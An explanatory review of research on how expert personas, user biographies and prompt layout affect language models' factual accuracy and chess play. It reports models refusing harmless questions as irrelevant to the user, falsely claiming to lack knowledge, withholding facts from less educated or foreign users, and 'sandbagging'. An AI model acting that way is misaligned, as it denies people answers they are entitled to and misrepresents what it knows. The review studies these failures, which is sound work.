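Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of personas on factual questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, and later versions of the paper added models from 2024. They tested 162 personas on 2,410 MMLU questions; 112 of the personas were occupations, and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. They used open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with up to about 70 billion parameters. No persona beat asking the question without one by a statistically significant margin. Some did worse, especially on Llama-3-70B, while none of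 the 162 had a significant effect on Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-72B.

A lawyer persona did better on legal questions than a doctor persona, but across all subjects, matching the persona to the subject raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. If expert personas gave access to stored expertise, matching them to the subject should have had the largest effect.

Zheng and colleagues did find a large improvement when they picked the best persona for each question after seeing which ones had worked. Luck could account for much of it, as with the best of many BERT templates. They also tried to choose a persona in advance. Their methods included a classifier that identified a question's subject 78% of the time and another that predicted which personas would succeed. Most of the methods did only slightly better than picking a persona at random, and on Qwen2.5-72B they did worse, which suggests that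 there was little pattern in which personas worked.

Personas have effects beyond those of rewording. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models and five datasets, and the personas produced more variation in every case. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. But irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. So when a persona lowers accuracy, the cause may be the extra text rather than the character.

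### Six models, 25 tries per question

Basil and colleagues at the Wharton business school, several of whom also worked on *Prompting Science Report 1*, used repeated trials to separate the effects of personas from noise. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions: the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, at a temperature of 1 and without worked examples.

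The study had twelve conditions, including a baseline with no persona. Eight gave the model the persona of a world-class expert with "deep knowledge" of physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, law, mathematics, economics or history. The other three personas were a layperson with no special training, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a four-year-old "who thinks the moon is made of cheese."

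On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model's score. The only significant gain came from the young child persona, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4, p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model. It could also be luck, since fifty comparisons with no real effects would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time. All three low-knowledge personas lowered o4-mini's score, and the toddler persona lowered GPT-4o's.

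On MMLU-Pro, no expert persona significantly improved the scores of five of the six models, and the researchers counted nine significant losses. The sixth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved with all five expert personas. The engineer added 8.9 points (3.3 to 14.8), while the toddler and the layperson lowered the score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain. It is odd that five different experts all helped on a test covering three subjects. If the personas were helping the model use specialist knowledge, the engineer should have helped mainly with engineering. All five gains are also measured against the same baseline, so the cause may be how Gemini 2.0 Flash handles the plain prompt.

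The researchers then sorted the GPQA Diamond results by how closely the persona matched the question. For a physics question, the physicist was a match, the mathematician was closely related and the economist was unrelated. None of the three groups did significantly better than the baseline. But a mismatch could make Gemini 2.5 Flash refuse to answer, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. With an unrelated expert persona, it refused an average of 10.56 times in 25. At that refusal rate, a model that is right 60% of the time when it answers would score only 35% if refusals count as wrong, even though the persona hadn't affected any of the facts it could recall.

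Two design features weaken the null result. The baseline kept the "very intelligent assistant" system prompt from the group's first report, so it wasn't entirely free of persona. The test was also too small to detect modest gains. The confidence interval for the young child persona extends about 7 points either side of the estimate, and if the experts' intervals were similar, the test would usually have missed a true gain of 3 points. Zheng and colleagues partly address both problems, though on older models, by using a control with no role and twelve times as many questions.

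### Better style, lower scores

Hu and colleagues found losses, whereas the Wharton group had mostly found no effect. They tested six smaller models with twelve personas: eight experts in areas such as mathematics or writing, and four defined by behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor. The tests covered factual knowledge (MMLU), the quality of open-ended answers (MT-Bench, which another model scores from 1 to 10) and refusal of harmful requests. The table gives MMLU accuracy for the five models in their main comparison. The two R1 models were trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its thinking before answering.

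| Model | No persona | Matching expert | Average of all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but the largest losses may have another cause. On the social science questions, the matching expert persona lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so failing to recall facts can't explain the drop. The persona more likely disrupted how the model gave its answers or how the answers were scored, as changes of layout did in the experiments by Sclar and colleagues. The losses of one to three points on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B are probably a better guide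 to the effect on knowledge.

Longer personas lowered accuracy more. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with the shortest and 66.3% with the longest. This fits poorly with the idea that personas bring out knowledge, because a fuller description of an expert should make the model more likely to write as an expert would.

Results on open-ended answers were mixed. Expert personas raised MT-Bench scores by 0.65 points for extracting information, 0.60 for science and technology and 0.40 for reasoning, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. The smaller differences may be noise, since the stated margins of error for single categories were often around half a point. Hu and colleagues attribute the science gain to a more structured layout, which the judging model preferred, and say the answers contained no new facts. The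 clearest benefit was in safety. The safety monitor persona raised the share of attacks refused on JailbreakBench from 53.2% to 70.9%.

Every persona, whatever its field, improved the two R1 models' scores for reasoning, coding and science. The researchers think that any long, structured opening led these models to reason more. This would also explain the gains from role-play on older models without assuming that the persona's expertise mattered.

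Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, a system designed to keep the gains from personas and avoid the losses. The model writes its own practice questions, answers each with and without a persona, and compares the two answers in both orders. If the persona's answer wins both times, it becomes training data for a small add-on to the network. A second component learns to predict from the question whether to turn on the add-on. For Qwen2.5-7B, it activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and around three-quarters of the safety ones. The average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76 while MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, so the improvement in style didn't depend on any change in factual recall.

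### Longer answers to open questions

Multiple-choice tests may miss a benefit that matters more in practice. An expert persona could change what a model includes when it has room to write. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini under four conditions. The prompt gave no role in one condition, named a general expert in the field in another, and used a detailed role retrieved from a library of 38 in the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which condition they came from.

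Compared with no role, the best of the retrieved-role conditions raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy went from 4.05 to 4.01, and the overall average from 4.39 to 4.38. Scores rose slightly on requests for advice, from 4.38 to 4.40, and fell on requests for an explanation, from 4.44 to 4.32. Answers with retrieved roles were also longer, and automated judges can favour length and professional vocabulary, so some of the gain in depth may reflect that bias.

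Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used newer models and more realistic tasks. They took logs of real conversations in which users had assigned a role, and rewrote each request in two versions, identical except that one left out the role. Both versions included the same checkable constraints, such as a word count or a fixed closing phrase. Another model then played the user for up to five exchanges. The table shows the change when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models.

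| Model | Expert depth | Complete, usable output | Followed every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −17.0 |

A program checked the constraints, so the last column doesn't depend on a judge. The gains in depth on most models remained after adjusting for length and changing the judge, and three human markers agreed with the judge about as well as they did with one another. But the difference in ratings for factual correctness changed sign when models from other companies did the judging, so we can't tell from this study whether a role made answers more accurate. Responses with a role also tended to contain slightly more unsupported statistics, names and citations, but this difference disappeared after adjusting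 for length.

In one example, a user asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model gave a method for handling rare cases and warned that the usual fluids could be dangerous after a brain injury. This doesn't show that the model needed a persona to produce that knowledge, because nothing suggests it would have failed a direct question about fluids and brain injury. The role seems to have changed which facts the model included in its answer. Neither study tried a prompt that asked for specialist detail without assigning a role, which might have had the same effect.

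### Why ignorance is easier to prompt than expertise

Across these studies, personas lower accuracy more readily than they raise it. This would happen if the default Assistant that Marks and colleagues describe already used most of the knowledge it could access. But the pattern is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because telling a model to be a toddler who gets things wrong is close to telling it to answer wrongly. A drop in accuracy then shows that the model followed the instruction, but gives little evidence of how close its default accuracy is to the highest it could reach.

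The models also followed the toddler persona only partly. A real four-year-old could only guess at PhD-level science questions, so if the models had been faithfully predicting what the character would know, accuracy should have collapsed in all six. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, it fell in only four. The null results may therefore have another explanation. In chat models, a persona may mostly affect tone, detail and willingness to answer, and have little effect on which facts the model can recall. Expert personas would then fail to help even if the default Assistant left a lot of knowledge unused. The experiments so far don't show which explanation is correct.

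The persona studies could also have signaled expertise the wrong way. Real experts rarely call themselves world-class in their writing, so using that phrase in a prompt may not lead the model to write as they do. A header naming two grandmasters above a chess game is closer to what appears in the training data. The author account also applies most directly to base models, which have no default Assistant, whereas every persona study described here used models trained to follow instructions.

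Average results could also hide facts that a model gives only under one persona. Basil and colleagues found that personas could change accuracy dramatically on individual questions, in both directions. Researchers would need new trials and a comparison with ordinary rewordings to show that such a change reflects persona-specific knowledge. Kim and colleagues (2025) raised reasoning accuracy by generating one answer with a persona and one without, then choosing between them. The gain may not come from the persona, because choosing between two answers can be more accurate than relying on one even when both come from the same prompt.

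Lennart Meincke, a co-author of the Wharton study, told Knowledge at Wharton that people once assumed personas would help a great deal, "but it matters less today." That may be right, but nobody has run the same factual test on older and newer models to show a decline. The newest models in the factual experiments, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025. Ji and colleagues tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on open-ended tasks with no answer key.

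## Telling the model who is asking

A prompt can also describe the user instead of giving the model a role, as in "I am an orthodontist" rather than "You are an orthodontist." The user's job may be a good reason to change the tone or difficulty of an answer, but it doesn't affect facts such as which river flows through a gorge. Even so, in tests, some models from 2024 gave far fewer correct answers for certain users than for others, apparently in large part because they declined to answer. Accuracy varied much less between users for most of the newer models tested.

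When a model fails to give a described user the right answer, there are three possibilities. The fact may be missing, in which case the model would fail without the description too. It may be withheld, meaning that the model gives it to an anonymous user but refuses or claims ignorance once it has the description. Or the model may give a tailored answer, one that replaces the fact because it seems to suit the user, such as a popular misconception for someone who sounds credulous. Most tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, which mixes these cases together:

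accuracy = share of questions answered × accuracy on those questions

As with Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals under mismatched expert personas, a lower score needn't mean that the answers themselves got worse.

### Users with little schooling

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, put short user biographies before questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They reported less accurate answers when the biography described the user as very uneducated rather than very educated, and called this sandbagging. One suspected cause is training on human ratings, since a rater who believes a misconception may prefer a reply that agrees with it. But Perez and colleagues reported no score without a biography, so the gap could have come from educated users getting better answers than usual.

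Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added that baseline in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B the TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. Their biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. One introduced Alexei, who has little schooling and lives in a Russian village, where he fishes and repairs old cars. For one comparison, they wrote pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The table shows accuracy on SciQ.

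| Model | No biography | US, educated | US, less educated | Iran, educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |

Only Claude's results fit the sandbagging explanation. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and Llama's fell by 12 to 23 points whoever was asking, dropping more for the educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text itself seems to have lowered Llama's accuracy, much as irrelevant details in a persona can.

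Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% with no biography and 3.0% for less educated Americans. It refused one question about the timing of ovulation, which it wrote "is not related to the topics you mentioned", such as fishing and cars. It answered the same question correctly for the other users, so it was withholding the fact. For the five biographies of less educated Iranian and Chinese users that have published scores, Claude's accuracy fell by an average of 11 points over the two tests. Its refusal rate for less educated foreign users was about 7 points higher than with no biography, so refusals could explain up to roughly two-thirds of the loss.

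GPT-4 almost never refused, but its SciQ score still fell by two or three points with six other biographies of less educated users, so the drop must have come from wrong answers. It is less clear whether GPT-4 tailored those answers to the users, because a wrong option in a science exam doesn't obviously suit anyone.

A replication did not reproduce the result of Poole-Dayan and colleagues. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) put "very educated" and "very uneducated" biographies before 750 hand-checked reasoning questions. Across six models, both kinds lowered accuracy by about 1%, and the difference between them was 0.1%. Both studies tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. The questions may also matter, since the replication tested reasoning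 rather than misconceptions. So may the biographies, since Claude's largest losses in the earlier study came when the user was both less educated and foreign. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of their study in March 2026, when the models in it were already about two years old or more.

### Six models and five kinds of question

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test, putting a short first-person description of the user before each question. They drew some descriptions at random from Persona Hub, a public collection compiled automatically from web text. These were unrelated to the question, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask about a biologist's education. The model under test wrote the other descriptions to fit each question. Some described a person likely to ask it. Others varied the user's authority, reading level or credulity,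 or made the user an adversary, such as a conspiracy theorist.

The questions came from five tests. SimpleQA and TriviaQA have questions with short factual answers, PubMedQA has biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, GPQA has hard multiple-choice science questions, and TabFact has statements to check against a table. Two classifiers removed questions that might be matters of opinion. Every model had a system prompt to act as an objective question-answering assistant. The results table gives accuracy in per cent without a description, then with a random one. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

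| Model | SimpleQA | PubMedQA | GPQA | TabFact | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.2 → 5.1* | 40.2 → 18.1* | 31.2 → 27.6 | 80.6 → 81.8 | 87.6 → 60.0* |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.1 → 10.3 | 45.0 → 36.0* | 36.9 → 34.2 | 80.0 → 76.9* | 89.5 → 88.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.5 → 31.4 | 53.2 → 44.1* | 54.7 → 54.0 | 87.2 → 87.4 | 92.8 → 92.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 4.5 → 4.0 | 48.0 → 39.9* | 30.8 → 31.4 | 64.3 → 61.1* | 78.5 → 78.4 |
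| Llama 4 Maverick | 22.2 → 19.7* | 49.4 → 45.1* | 63.6 → 63.1 | 88.6 → 87.4 | 89.1 → 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.1 → 27.3 | 45.1 → 41.8* | 62.6 → 60.4 | 91.2 → 91.8 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

The significance test, McNemar's, looks only at questions where the verdict changed. If b questions went from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, the simplest form of the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 60 changes for the worse and 40 for the better, it is 4. Random variation between runs should produce about as many changes in each direction, so it is unlikely to produce a large value.

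Eleven of the 30 scores fell significantly and none rose. Outside PubMedQA, only Claude 3 Sonnet lost more than about three points on any test. Its PubMedQA score of 18% is well below the 33% that guessing among three answers would give, so it must often have given no usable answer. All six models lost points on PubMedQA, perhaps because models tend to refer people with no medical background to a doctor when they ask a medical question.

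User descriptions that matched the question raised PubMedQA scores significantly for three models, by 7.4 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1. Some answers may appear only for the right kind of user, but the gains could also have simpler explanations. Models may just refuse less often when the user is someone who would plausibly ask the question. The descriptions could also have contained hints, since the models wrote them to fit the questions. One of the authority descriptions mentioned German universities when the question was where the biologist Jürgen Aschoff studied medicine.

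The user's authority had no consistent effect. On PubMedQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 57.6% right for users with the least authority and 56.2% for those with the most, which is hard to reconcile with sandbagging. Describing how credulous the user was had a larger effect. On SimpleQA, the same model's accuracy fell from 31.5% to 14.5% for a credulous user and 16.0% for a sceptical one. Opposite descriptions would probably not have had such similar effects if the model were tailoring its answers to the user's beliefs. Both descriptions mention how carefully the user checks claims, which may have made the model less likely to give answers it was unsure of. That would explain why its accuracy on the much easier TriviaQA questions stayed above 91% for both users. If this is right, its accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it did answer should have risen.

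### What the models did instead of answering

Akpinar and colleagues also examined 2,000 cases in which a random description had changed whether the answer was correct. One author worked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to sort these cases into four overlapping groups.

In the largest group, 868 cases, the models falsely claimed to lack knowledge. Another category covers 229 cases in which they withheld information because of what the user seemed to want it for. When a Salvation Army retiree asked whether knee strength and walking ability are related in Parkinson's disease, a model replied, "I do not have the relevant expertise or information". Without the description of the user, it had correctly said yes. But a model could guess "yes", so a single correct answer is weak evidence that it knew the fact.

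The evidence is better for open questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely. One model could name Greece as the country whose parliament is called the Vouli, but withheld the answer from a safecracker, responding "I cannot assist with any illegal activities related to safecracking". Models refused on ethical grounds like this in 65 cases, and in 206 others because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. For example, a Colombian swimmer who asked who invented the hovercraft was refused an answer because the question "does not seem to be related to your background".

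In 35 cases the model answered as if it were the user. An orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, and the model replied, "As an orthodontist providing career guidance, my knowledge is focused on dentistry". It could name the Danube when it had no user description, so it wasn't missing the fact. Claude 3 Opus had also taken on the identity of the less educated foreign users, telling one of them, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." In these cases the user description acted as a persona, with much the same result as assigning the model an ignorant character.

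These counts don't measure how often each failure happens in general, because the sample included only answers whose correctness had changed. Many of those answers probably came from Claude 3 Sonnet, which had by far the largest losses. Some of the changes were probably noise between runs.

The system prompt telling the model to be objective provides further evidence that many of the facts were available. Random descriptions changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SimpleQA accuracy by 22% of its baseline without the prompt, compared with 0.3% when it was included. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the change shrank from 89% to 58%. The prompt contains none of the facts being tested, so it can't have supplied the answers.

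### Telling the three cases apart

A better test would be to ask each question many times with the description and many times without it, counting correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers separately. Suppose a model gets a question right in 23 of 25 runs without the description, but gives 4 right answers and 21 refusals with it. The model is then withholding an answer it can clearly produce. Asking for a best guess after each refusal would help to confirm this, provided the follow-up gives no hint.

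If the description instead produces 4 right answers and 21 wrong ones, the model may be tailoring its answers to the user, or the extra text may be distracting it. Researchers could check by using the same sentence to describe someone other than the user. If accuracy falls just as far, the cause is the extra text. They could also reverse the user's beliefs and see whether the wrong answers change to match. If a model gives only 3 right answers out of 25 in the plain condition, researchers would need to try other ordinary wordings before concluding that it lacks the fact.

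### Evidence from newer models

In *ConsistencyAI* (2025), Banyas, Sharma and colleagues tested 25 models in November 2025. They asked each model for five facts on each of 15 topics, once for each of 100 user descriptions, and as a control repeated the request 100 times with a single description. They converted each reply into a vector and measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Average similarity across different users ranged from 0.67 to 0.91 depending on the model. The researchers concluded that a description could affect the content of a reply as well as its style. However, they didn't check whether the facts were true, and because the request was for any five facts, a farmer and a banker could get different lists with no errors in either.

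*When Personalization Misleads* (2026) provides more direct evidence of tailoring. It reports that personalised models sometimes gave answers that agreed with a user's history rather than with the truth. Adjusting the models while they generated their answers substantially improved accuracy. The adjustment probably couldn't have supplied facts the models had never learned, so at least some of the correct answers were still available.

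Real users seldom give a biography, and less direct cues can have different effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, but not when the request only used features of African American English. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on writing tasks and found that prompts in less fluent English got lower-quality replies. The replies reflected the prompt's vocabulary and rhetorical quality but didn't copy its misspellings. This resembles Codex writing buggier code after buggy code, though it concerns writing quality rather than factual knowledge.

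In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues used real conversations instead of biographies. They added questions about topics such as benefits, medical care and salaries to the end of each conversation and compared the advice that three open models gave to different groups. No two groups got different answers to more than two in 50 of the yes-or-no questions. Recommended salaries differed by no more than $883 between groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's background did. A stronger model, Kimi K2.6, did no better than random guessing when asked to infer users' education from their conversations. A model that can't infer its users' education is unlikely to give them worse answers because of it, unless they mention it.

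## Chess skill that appears in one format and not another

Chess is the clearest known case of an ability that depends on how a prompt is laid out. In September 2023, people discovered that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play about as well as a decent club player when given the written record of a game to continue. GPT-4, which is better at most things, played far worse when it received the moves as chat messages. A model is also less likely to do well by luck at chess than on quiz questions, because a typical game takes about 40 moves from each side and a few bad ones usually lose it.

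### Game records and ratings

Chess players store games in a text format called Portable Game Notation, or PGN. A header lists the players, their ratings and the result, and the moves follow in numbered pairs, with White's first. This invented record stops just before White's third move:

```
[White "Kasparov, Garry"]
[Black "Polgar, Judit"]
[Result "1-0"]
[WhiteElo "2810"]
[BlackElo "2690"]

1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.
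```

Here "e4" means that a pawn moves to the square e4, "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3, and "1-0" means that White won. The record doesn't show the board, so a model that continues it has to work out the position from the list of moves, rather like a person playing blindfolded.

The ratings are on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in rating into an expected score. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and player A's expected score against player B is

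E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player rated 1750 has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−1), or 0.91, against one rated 1350, which is 91 points from 100 games. By rearranging the formula, we can estimate a player's unknown rating R_A from their average score E against opponents with a known rating R_B: R_A = R_B + 400 log₁₀(E/(1 − E)).

### Continuing the game

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) describes connecting gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to Lichess, a chess site. OpenAI had trained this model to follow instructions, but it is a completion model, so it continues plain text instead of replying to messages. Carlini gave it a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, followed by the moves so far. It never made an illegal move in at least a few thousand moves, and it beat Carlini, a casual player.

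The model was still predicting text, which doesn't always produce the best move. In the Bongcloud, a joke opening, White brings the king out on move two. Black should develop pieces normally, but the model brought out its own king, probably because online opponents often reply that way.

Carlini also tested the model on several thousand Lichess puzzles, which ask for a winning sequence of moves. He presented each position once with the moves from the real game and once with a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same board. The model did only half as well with the absurd history. One possible explanation is that the model predicts what the same kind of player would do next, so bizarre moves lead it to predict more bad ones. Carlini offered a second explanation, that the strange moves may have made the model's representation of the board less accurate.

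His result does count against a third possibility, that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine. One reader was ready to bet on this in the comments on a later post by the blogger Dynomight. But an engine chooses its move from the position, so an absurd move history shouldn't have halved its score.

*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) measured the model's strength more reliably, using 878 automated games on a budget of $100. Most were against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, weakened to estimated ratings between 1300 and 2000. The completion models received a game record to continue, while the chat models received a system prompt casting them as a top grandmaster, then each move as a separate message. The table covers the games against Stockfish, with illegal moves counted as losses.

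| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 98% | – |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | – |

In the games without an illegal move, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 38.5%, which the Elo formula converts to a rating about 80 points below its average opponent's. Acher's final estimate of its rating was 1750, give or take 50, at a temperature of zero. Raising the temperature to 0.8 lowered the rating by more than 200 points.

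The 16% figure understates the model's reliability. In 53 of those 70 games, the "illegal move" was "1-0" or the start of it, meaning the model had ended the record with a win for White. It was nearly always playing Black when it did this, and Black was clearly losing in 44 of the 48 such games that Acher analysed. Acher's prompt may have encouraged this, because its header gave the result as 1-0 even when the model played Black. Other failures were comments or a pawn promotion that didn't name the new piece. Excluding all of these, 1.4% of games contained an illegal move. GPT-4's errors, by contrast, were mostly moves that the pieces couldn't make.

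Acher also started 73 games with random moves, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played an illegal move in only two of them. This is some evidence against the idea that strange move histories make the model track the board less accurately, though Carlini's absurd histories were probably harder to follow. Acher didn't rate the model's play in these games because the random moves usually left one side winning.

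He called his results the first solid evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at a well-defined task. But the chat models were also prompted differently from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the prompts.

### Grandmasters in the header

Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had a chess rating of 1742 with the original header, which named Carlsen. Its rating was 1752 when Acher tried a header with different names, a lower-profile event and player ratings about 150 to 200 points lower. Some people had believed that the model played well because the header named Carlsen. Carlini doubted this but didn't test it.

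This is a weak test of whether the players' strength matters. Both headers named elite players, so the model was imitating strong chess either way. The second header was also used in only 99 games, which gives a standard error of about 35 points, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. A better test would compare a header listing 2800-rated players with one listing 1200-rated players.

One would expect naming grandmasters to have only a small effect. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024) in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, the chess games in GPT-4's training data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was trained on a similar collection, it would have seen few records of weak play, so even a game record that didn't name grandmasters would suggest a strong player.

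Asking a chat model to play well doesn't seem to help much either. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests of gpt-3.5-turbo in which adding "play at a 2000 elo level" to the system prompt made very little difference. The model did choose better moves in games between strong players than in games between weak ones. That fits the author account, but the positions in the two sets of games also differed, and some may have been easier.

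### GPT-4o catches up

In November 2024, Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish on its weakest setting in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the prompt cast the model as a grandmaster and asked for the next move in standard notation. OpenAI's models had up to ten tries at a legal move. If none was legal, a program picked a legal move at random. Dataconomy reported that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, lost all 50 of its games. Larger and newer models also did badly, and only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well.

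A week later, Dynomight had got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by changing only the prompt. According to Willison, the two most helpful changes were including three examples, each with a list of moves and the expected reply, and having GPT-4o write out the whole game so far before adding its move. In a game on 19 November, GPT-4o with both changes beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (Lichess, 2024). One game is little evidence of relative strength, and Dynomight tried many prompts, so the final result may partly reflect picking the best one. Still, GPT-4o had gone from losing to a very weak opponent to roughly matching a model that played at club level.

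Three examples can show a model that the task is to extend a game record and that the reply should contain only a move, but they can't teach it chess. The earlier experiments with gpt-3.5-turbo suggest that the quality of the examples matters. Adding three sample moves to the system prompt in those experiments made the model much more likely to play illegal moves. The samples came without any games, and one of them, "aRxd3#", isn't valid notation.

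Repeating the moves probably helps because it makes the end of the chat look like a game record. In an ordinary chat, the moves are in the user's message, and the model has to start a new message with a single move, which is an uncommon kind of text. Once the model has written "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3." itself, the most likely continuation is White's third move. Repetition also gives the network more computation before it has to choose a move, which could help it work out where the pieces are. An experiment could separate these explanations by having the model write an equal amount of unrelated text before its move. If that helped as much, the extra computation would be the cause.

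### A space at the end

Dynomight also noticed that open models played much worse if the prompt ended with a space, as in "1. e4 e5 2. " rather than "1. e4 e5 2.". *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (Cook, 2025) retells the explanation that tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word that follows it. In a normal record, the model reads "2." and then predicts a token that begins with a space, such as the first part of " Nf3". If the prompt already ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token, and the model must start the move without the usual space, after a sequence of tokens that was rare in its training data. The two prompts look the same to a person, much like the separators that changed scores on multiple-choice tests.

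Leaving the space out can also cause errors. Players write castling on one side of the board as "O-O" and on the other as "O-O-O". When one of Carlini's colleagues castled with "O-O", the model continued the text with "-O", changing the colleague's move to castling on the other side. Carlini fixed this by adding a space in that one situation.

Some notation gives the model information it would otherwise have to work out. Prince describes ChessGPT, a small model trained only on about 16 million game records, which marked every move that gave check with a "+". When researchers removed the "+" in positions with a check, the model's chance of predicting an illegal move rose to nearly 40%. The check could still be worked out from the moves alone, but the model evidently depended on the sign. Removing it exposed a gap in what the model could work out for itself, whereas the trailing space seems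 to have blocked play that the open models could manage.

### Hidden, damaged or never learned

GPT-4 and the other chat models played much worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The chat format may hide their skill, the training that turned them into chat models may have damaged it, or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been trained on more chess.

GPT-4o played chess much better when its prompt looked more like a game record, with no change to its weights. This is the result we would expect if the chat format hides the skill, and it is good evidence that the model already had at least some of it.

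If chat training damages the skill, chat models should stay behind gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct whatever the prompt. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* gives this some support. It measured how often gpt-3.5-turbo made an illegal move at random points in real games. Across the prompts that nearly always produced a validly written move, the rate ranged from about 5% to a little over 25%. When given a game record to continue, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct made illegal moves 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black.

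The researchers then trained gpt-3.5-turbo on good chess moves, separately for each prompt. Some prompts showed the whole game in one block of text, while others alternated the moves between user and assistant messages. Training removed most of the differences among the one-block prompts, and the resulting models often chose the same moves. The versions trained on alternating messages still made more illegal moves, even though the text was almost the same. No version became as reliable as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

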